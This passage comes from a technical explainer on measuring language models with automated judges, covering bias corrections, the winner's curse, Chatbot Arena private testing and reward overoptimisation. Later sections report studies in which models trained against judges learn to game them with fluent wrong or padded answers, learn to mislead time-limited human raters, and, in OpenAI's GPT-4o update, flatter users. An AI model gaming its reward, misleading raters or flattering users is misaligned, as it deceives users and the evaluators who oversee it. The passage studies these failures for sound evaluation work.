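Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. In the first set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other. Even at moderate values of J, intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap too seldom, and coverage worsened as J fell. Correcting each model with its own labels removed much of the bias, but the Rogan–Gladen estimates were then very noisy. PPI++ intervals stayed close to their intended 95% coverage.

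The second set of simulations fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had larger bias and lower coverage than the raw averages. Fiedler points out that these simulations favour PPI++, because the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population.

A test on MMLU-Pro used real answers. Fiedler compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as one of two judges. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. A random third of the questions supplied the labels. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

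| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge averages | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

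Gemma was the better model in biology, but Qwen came out ahead with high confidence under both the raw averages and the shared correction. The shared correction only divided the raw gap by Qwen's J of 0.38. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with a shared-correction estimate of −21.8 points.

The published error rates suggest that the judges' sensitivity matters more than their low specificity on Gemma's biology answers, which Fiedler stresses. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, while its specificity for the two models differed by only five points. The judge assessed the reasoning, but the answer key covered only the final option, so some of these rejections may have been fair criticism of poor reasoning that reached the right answer.

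PPI++ gave the right sign but overestimated Gemma's lead. With twice as many labels, its interval still excluded the true difference for both judges. The single random split of the questions is a likely cause. When J is low, PPI++ stays close to the average of the human labels, and the labelled questions probably happened to suit Gemma better than the other questions did. This would also explain why the estimates from the two judges were so similar.

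#### Using J and ΔJ as warning signs

Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler proposes checking that J is high enough for both models and that ΔJ, the difference between their J values, is close to zero. In biology, both checks showed clear problems. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

However, passing the checks does not make a shared correction safe. In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero for both judges, but the shared correction favoured Qwen even though the models were almost equally accurate. In engineering, Mistral Large's ΔJ interval also included zero, but the shared correction estimated Gemma's lead at 20.8 points instead of 1.2.

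One reason is that ΔJ is imprecise. Even with about 430 labelled answers per model, the maths test gave intervals for ΔJ more than 0.2 wide. A mismatch small enough to fit inside such an interval can change which of two close models ranks higher.

ΔJ also misses some mismatches completely. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards B, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, compared with 0.8 and 0.8 for A. J is 0.6 for both models, so ΔJ is zero, but correcting B's score with A's rates would overestimate its accuracy by 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percentage points. A judge biased towards B's style would produce this kind of mismatch. Evaluators should therefore compare the sensitivities and specificities separately. Fiedler recommends reporting both with confidence intervals, alongside J and ΔJ.

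An estimate of the gap between two models can also be accurate by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw averages were 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, while the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both averages were about 39 points too high, so the errors nearly cancelled when one was subtracted from the other.

Fiedler describes the checks as warnings and does not set a pass mark for either. They also require labels for both models, which removes much of the saving that made a shared correction attractive. An evaluator who has those labels can use them directly in PPI++ to compare the models. The evidence comes from two small models, two judges and four subjects, so it shows that sign reversals happen but not how common they are.

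### Why the highest score is too high

Even if every model's score is unbiased, the highest of several scores is biased upwards. The evaluator picks a model partly because it is good and partly because its random error was favourable.

Suppose ten models are all 70% accurate, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the top score will average about 73.1%, which is 3.1 points too high. A developer comparing it with an old model known to be 70% accurate would report a three-point improvement that does not exist. The top model's ordinary 95% confidence interval would miss its true accuracy about 22% of the time.

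| Equally good candidates | Average excess in the top score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Testing all the models on the same prompts reduces the excess, because a lucky set of prompts raises every score together. If the errors in the ten scores have a correlation of 0.43, about the same as in the paired example above, the excess falls from 0.031 to 0.023.

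Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and managers choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. This gap is smaller on average when the options' true values are further apart, because luck is then less likely to determine the choice. Smith and Winkler later found a programming error in their simulations and published new figures, which show the same pattern, in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

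#### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, called shrinkage, the evaluator moves every score towards the average of all the candidates:

shrunk score = average + w × (measured score − average),

where

w = variance of true quality/(variance of true quality + squared standard error).

If the two variances are equal, w is one-half, so we should expect half of any measured lead to be real. For example, if ten models have an average score of 0.70 and the best one scores 0.74, its expected accuracy is 0.72. If quality and noise are normally distributed and the evaluator has the right variances, the shrunk score needs no further adjustment for picking the highest-scoring model. It is already the expected quality given all the scores, and the choice adds no information to them.

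Shrinkage can change the ranking if some scores are more precise than others. If the average score is 0.70 and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.78 with a standard error of 0.04 shrinks to 0.716. A score of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.01 shrinks only to 0.748, so it now ranks higher.

The method needs no new labels, but the evaluator has to estimate how much true quality varies across models. A common estimate is the variance of the measured scores minus the squared standard error, which is rough with only ten models. If w appears to be 0.5, an error of one standard deviation in the measured variance would move it to about 0.05 or 0.66, depending on the direction of the error. Shrinkage also underrates a truly exceptional model, and it makes sense only if the candidates are similar enough for their average to be a reasonable starting point.

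#### Testing the winner again

The other remedy is to score the winner on a fresh random sample and report only the new result. This estimate is unbiased because the new sample played no part in choosing the winner. At 70% accuracy, a standard error of 0.02 requires 525 judgements per model, or 5,250 for ten models. Retesting the winner adds 525 judgements, or 10% more.

The evaluator has to discard the first score, since averaging it with the retest score would keep half of the bias. The evaluator also shouldn't retest the second-best model if the winner disappoints and then report whichever retest looks better. A fresh sample shows how good the chosen model is, but not whether one of the other nine was better.

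### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company that can test many versions of a model in private and publish one score can benefit from this bias. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

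Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated a developer that keeps the best of many variants. The paper's summary of this simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures are hard to reconcile because, for normally distributed scores, the first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

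Arena, which runs the site, objected in a 2025 reply that the simulation's variance was arbitrary. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and would fall to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

Both sides are partly right because private testing has two effects, one of which is to select lucky scores. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points on the usual Elo scale, so the best score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. The identical copies also differed by about as much as chance would predict, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that difference.

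The other effect is that developers select variants that visitors really prefer. Fresh votes do not remove the resulting gain in score, because it is not an error. Arena considers it useful that developers can find their best model. However, the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt, so a higher rank is weaker evidence that the company generally builds better models.

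The dispute also concerned who knew about private testing. Arena said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests the old rules had been unclear.

Singh and colleagues also complained about access to the site's data, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an automated judge, so the experiment does not show how much human votes would change.

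#### What has changed since

A second problem in Meta's case was that the Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was not the version Meta released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. Developers who want a score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of October 2026).

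The policy still lets developers test several variants and see the results in private, with no limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Instead, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised 2,000 fresh votes for models from a group of more than ten variants. The current rule covers every privately tested model but no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

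A label alone does not remove the bias. If Arena pooled 3,000 private votes that put a model's score 11 points too high with 2,000 fresh ones, the score would still be about 7 points too high. Using only the fresh votes would eliminate the excess. Arena has recalculated scores this way at least once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

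### Showing how uncertain a ranking is

A rank set lists all the positions that a model could plausibly hold. To construct one, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the difference between every pair of models. If an interval excludes zero, one model is clearly better than the other. Among K models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are clearly better,

worst possible rank = K − number of models that are clearly worse.

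Suppose four models score 1,500, 1,480, 1,460 and 1,420, and every difference has a margin of error of 30 points:

| Model | Score | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | none | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,480 | none | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,460 | A | D | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1,420 | A, B, C | none | 4 |

The intervals have to be wide enough to be correct for all pairs at once. Ten models form 45 pairs, so we would expect about two separate 95% intervals to miss the true difference. If all the intervals are correct, so are all the rank sets.

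These sets can be very wide in practice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026. The first-place model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

### When earlier votes decide which models meet next

A platform can narrow the most important rank sets by collecting votes where they are most informative, such as between models near the top. But choosing pairs unevenly can change the ranking that the usual Bradley–Terry fit produces.

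In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the three get equal scores if each pair meets equally often. If visitors saw A against B ten times as often as either other pair, the fit would rank A first, C second and B last. People's preferences would be the same in both cases, and more votes would not correct the ranking.

Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair, as in importance sampling. The scores then estimate what the Bradley–Terry model would give if every pair were compared equally often. Arena also reweights its votes for this purpose.

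The weights make rarely chosen pairs very noisy, so the method, PP-Rank, adds an automated judge. For the win rate in a single pair, its estimate is approximately

λ × (judge's average prediction on unrated prompts) + (1/T) × Σ (vote − λ × judge's prediction)/π,

where T is the total number of votes on all pairs, the sum covers the votes on this pair, and π is the probability of choosing it. This is the PPI++ formula with an extra weight of 1/π. PP-Rank applies the same idea to the equations that determine the Bradley–Terry scores, then constructs rank sets from them. The platform has to know π for every vote, keep it above some minimum for every pair, and use a selection rule that settles down over time.

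The test of PP-Rank used stored answers from ten models, with another model simulating the visitors' votes. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had scored. The platform chose a pair from the five current leaders 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. With ordinary PPI++, intervals that should have had 90% coverage for every pair had 0% coverage for at least one. The lowest coverage with PP-Rank was 88%. Compared with reweighted votes alone, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36% and the average width of the rank sets by 10%.

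In another test, the platform could confidently identify the best model in 38% of trials with random pairs, 52% when it concentrated on models that might still be the best, and 74% when it also used the judge.

These gains are probably larger than a real platform would see, because in the simulation the same two answers always received the same vote. Real votes are noisy, and judges would have saved few of them in the Chatbot Arena data discussed earlier. Sargent and colleagues also prove that when votes are noisy, even a platform with a good judge must keep sampling a pair to estimate its win rate with the usual precision.

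## Measuring a model that was optimised against its judge

The corrections described so far assume that the judge had no influence on the outputs it scores. But developers often use the same judge to improve the model. They generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or they use the scores as the reward in training. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the judge overrates.

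Take the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The model is 70% accurate, and 87.5% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. Suppose the developer now draws ten answers per prompt and returns one that the judge accepts. Almost every prompt has at least one, so the judge's average rises from 0.72 to almost 1.00. If all prompts are equally hard, the true accuracy of the returned answers is 0.875. Correcting the new average with the old 200 labels gives:

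| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.875 |
| Raw judge average | 1.00 |
| PPI | 0.98 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.17 |
| EIF | 0.875 |

PPI and Rogan–Gladen fail because the judge's error rates on the returned answers differ greatly from its error rates on answers in general. The judge accepted every returned answer, so on these answers its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and Youden's J is 0.

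The EIF estimator is right only because selecting on the verdict leaves the share of correct answers among accepted ones unchanged. This fails if prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model is 95% accurate on half of the prompts and 45% accurate on the other half. The expected counts in the calibration set are the same as before, but the true accuracy after selection is only 85%, because the developer now returns an accepted answer to every hard prompt and only 71% of those answers are correct.

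Training can cause larger errors, because the model may learn to write wrong answers of a kind that the calibration set never contained.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that a proxy, such as a reward model or an automated judge, scores highest. Here n is the number of draws, not the number of outputs without human labels. This is the simplest form of optimisation to analyse because the model does not change.

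An evaluator could measure the result by repeating the procedure many times and labelling each winner. OpenAI describes a more efficient estimator in a 2022 post on Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure). The evaluator draws a single set of N outputs, obtains a reference score for each, and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

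1. There are C(N, n) possible groups of n outputs.
2. The output with rank r wins its group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. This happens in C(r − 1, n − 1) groups.
3. Averaging the winner's reference score over all groups therefore gives

estimate = Σ [C(r − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)] × (reference score of the output with rank r).

Every group is a random sample of n outputs, so its winner's reference score is an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n mean. The average over all groups is therefore also unbiased, and the same N labels can be used for every n up to N.

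Suppose four outputs have reference scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, in rising order of proxy score, and suppose the proxy scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Mean reference score | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.45 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.52 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.48 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 4.00 |

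The reference score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. This pattern is called overoptimisation. An evaluator who saw only the proxy score would choose n = 4, which is worse than picking an output at random.

The last row depends on a single label, so evaluators need to average such curves over many prompts. The top-ranked output has a weight of n/N. With N = 64 and n = 32, the five highest-ranked outputs have 97% of the weight, so an evaluator interested only in that n could label those five and ignore the rest. If reference scores lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the rest changes the estimate by less than 0.03.

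The curve gives little information about values of n above N. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a proxy is wrong only in the top fraction δ of its scores, the best-of-n mean changes by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the reference score. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1.6% of the range at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. A test at n = 16 could easily miss a fault that ruins the results at n = 1,000.

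### Distance from the original model

Researchers often measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original models. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n without ties,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the winner's position in the original distribution of proxy scores, from 0 to 1. A single draw has density 1 at every u, and the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n draws is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

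The divergence grows slowly, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to move that far from the original model.

At small divergences from the original model, best-of-n improves a model more per nat than reinforcement learning does, so two models with equal divergence may not have improved equally. OpenAI's best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, outperformed the reinforcement learning version, although best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the original.

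### The gold reward model experiments

Tracing a curve like the one in the table takes many labels, especially when the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised versions of GPT-3 against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

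Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Measured from the initial model's score, the gold scores followed two curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α mainly sets the early gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400.

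Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during training had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Using a gold model in place of human raters leaves several things untested. The gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so its labels had none of the noise of human ratings. The proxies shared its architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real settings. Like the substitute that Wen and colleagues built, the gold model stands in for human choices, so the experiment does not measure θ − τ, the gap between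 those choices and quality.

Researchers still use this design because it takes few resources. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for best-of-n with n up to 405.

### Tests with answer keys

A gold model is unnecessary when answers can be checked. Gui and colleagues used public data containing 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. They tested 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 pairs of reward model and task.

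The answers in the top eighth of proxy scores were less accurate than average in only six of these, all on MBPP+, a coding test. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, and it fell by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The data come from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

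*RewardBench 2* (2025) also suggests that using a reward model to select among a few responses is usually safe. Across 113 reward models, scores on its benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average task performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a useful guide to choosing a reward model for selection among a small number of responses.

Training against a judge can do far more damage. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Four of the twelve combinations of judge and model show the range of results for the smaller model:

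| Judge | Accuracy on new problems | Answers the judge accepted | Wrong training answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

Each arrow goes from the value before training to the value after 150 steps. In the last column, the second value is an average over steps 101 to 150. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. At that rate, even a model that never made a mistake would have only 80% of its answers accepted. Acceptance of 91% or 100% is therefore a sign that the old error rates no longer apply, and an evaluator can spot it without new labels.

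Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points at any stage in any of the twelve combinations. When Wang instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so its lack of improvement under the judges may have had other causes. However, its accuracy did not fall steeply with the answer key, as it had under the judges.

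The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Stronger judges were generally fooled less, but all the models were small, and judges of similar size from different companies varied widely.

### Tests on open-ended tasks

When a task has no answer key, the evidence depends on who supplies the reference judgements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. After training, the model's score on lists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

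Answers had become about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Physicians wrote the criteria, but another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers. The measured loss was smaller with a second judge, which came from the same family as the training judge.

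Using a different automated judge may not be enough to measure the model's quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges, which work through a problem before giving a verdict, learned to produce outputs that also deceived other judges and scored well on the ArenaHard benchmark.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

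However, using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a training run in which the model's rating under its own training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating under a common reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this is not evidence that people would judge the model's quality to have declined.

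In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained model to the original in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, so training seems to have helped. A majority vote of four automated judges favoured the trained model by a wider margin, 63.3% to 13.3%. The study was small and the raters were not experts.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human and automated rankings mostly agreed, except on a model trained against a reward model whose scores rose with answer length. The trained model soon wrote the longest answers allowed, and people rated it lower than the automated judge did. These comparisons show whether people liked the trained models, but not when during training their opinion began to change.

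### When more selection keeps helping

Whether best-of-n keeps improving depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a simple model,

proxy score = true quality + error,

where quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. A very high score can come from high quality, a large error or both. If large errors are rare enough, high quality is the more likely explanation.

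Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The table shows the share of good outputs at each proxy score for four kinds of error:

| Error | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 38% | 82% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 27% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 36% | 75% | 68% | 55% |
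| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones | 55% | 67% | 2% | almost 0% |

Under a normal distribution, large errors become rare so quickly that more selection always helps. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so the benefit levels off. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common. An error of 20 is then almost as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. As n grows, average quality falls back to its level before selection.

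In the last row, the errors are still normally distributed but are no longer independent of quality. They vary more for bad outputs, so the highest scores almost always belong to bad outputs. More selection eventually makes the results worse than choosing at random. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one proxy failed even though it ranked outputs correctly 83% of the time.

A real judge's errors usually depend on what it is judging, which is a serious objection to relying on the independent model. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may keep rewarding length well after extra text stops helping. A persuasive wrong answer poses a similar problem, since its persuasiveness makes it worse and also raises its score. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent normal errors cannot by themselves explain the falling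 gold scores in their experiments.

Even if the errors were independent, an evaluator could not confirm from a limited sample that their tails are light. In simulations using a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the starting average. The tail conditions help explain why selection works or fails, but an evaluator still has to test a larger n before using it.

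### Reward errors that do no harm

Not every mistake by a judge makes training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, the training pressure towards an output is

probability of the output × (its reward − the model's average reward).

An error in the reward for a bad output usually does no harm if the reward is still below the model's initial average reward, because training will push the model away from that output anyway. An error on an output the model almost never produces also has little effect, but the longer training lasts, the rarer the output has to be for this to be guaranteed.

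Some of the judge's errors help training. Suppose a model's average reward is 0.4, and it gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 with a probability of 30% and an excellent answer worth 1.0 with a probability of 1%. The pressure towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for the excellent one. Training with the correct rewards may therefore get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would remove the pressure towards it and could speed up learning.

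The proofs assume a single prompt, exact calculations of the training pressure, and a model much simpler than a neural network. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward model accuracy that accounted for this harm typically predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak.

A judge that underrates mediocre answers may be useful for training, but its average score will be too low for any model that gives many of them. Its usefulness in training and its accuracy as a measure therefore need separate tests.

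### Collecting new labels after optimisation

As with any change of population, the safest course is to label the optimised model's own outputs:

1. Choose several levels of optimisation in advance, such as n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, or a series of training checkpoints. Include the original model and at least one level beyond the one planned for release.
2. Draw prompts at random from the population of interest, leaving out any used in training, and use the same prompts at every level.
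3. Obtain reference labels from a source outside the training loop, such as an answer key or people whose ratings did not train the reward model. Hide the proxy score and the level of optimisation from raters.
4. Estimate the mean at each level from that level's labels, using PPI++ if the judge still predicts them.
5. Compare the reference and proxy curves. If the reference curve determines which level to release, measure that level again with new labels, as when retesting the winner among several models.

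For best-of-n, one labelled pool covers every value of n up to N. Training requires new labels for each checkpoint, so 500 labels at each of five checkpoints would cost $1,000 at $0.40 per label.

An automated judge can help decide where to spend the budget for human labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap between their grades. The paper says the stronger judge is not ground truth, but an evaluator could concentrate human labels around the checkpoints where the two judges begin to diverge.

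Evaluators can't always reuse their old labels by giving more weight to outputs that the new model is likely to produce. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and it ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, no better than guessing. The old model had rarely produced the kinds of answers typical of the new ones, so there was little to reweight.

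An audit worked better. The evaluator converts judge scores with the old calibration set, as in the EIF estimator, then checks on a small new sample whether the converted scores and the reference labels have the same average. The old calibration passed for three new versions of the system but overestimated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. A deliberately unhelpful model is also probably easier to catch than one optimised against the judge.

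The audit also needs enough labels to detect a realistic change. With 200 new labels and the judge from the earlier example, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.026, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the old calibration. The audit would detect a shift of seven percentage points about 80% of the time, but it would usually miss a shift of three points, which could be larger than the improvement the developer hopes to measure.

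## Checking whether human ratings still follow quality

Every correction so far moves an estimate towards θ, the expected reference judgement. The remaining error, θ − τ, depends on the raters' mistakes. In the earlier example, 60% of a model's outputs are good. Raters accept 95% of the good outputs (s = 0.95) and 22.5% of the bad ones (a = 0.225), so θ is 0.66.

If s and a never changed, raters would still put two versions of a model in the right order on average. But if a new version makes as many mistakes as the old one and they are harder to notice, a might rise to 0.40. θ would then rise from 0.66 to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, and the developer would report a seven-point improvement even though the model is no better. More ratings from the same people would only make the false improvement look more certain.

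### Too little time or expertise

Checking an answer often takes longer than raters have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which most adults would need around 15 minutes to read. Even before the researchers trained the model to win approval, the raters were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

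In the same study, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The dataset's makers, who had no time limit, wrote an average of 34 per problem. A program that fails only on large or unusual inputs would probably pass the students' tests.

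### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

Raters who cannot check a claim may judge it by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using models that are now obsolete. They used hidden instructions to make the models write more cautiously or assertively, or in simpler or more complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs for each type of error.

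The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported more. The researchers concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this does not prove that an assertive tone raised the ratings. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A developer who relied on the average rating could therefore raise the score by making a model refuse less and invent more.

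### Answers that please the user

People also tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

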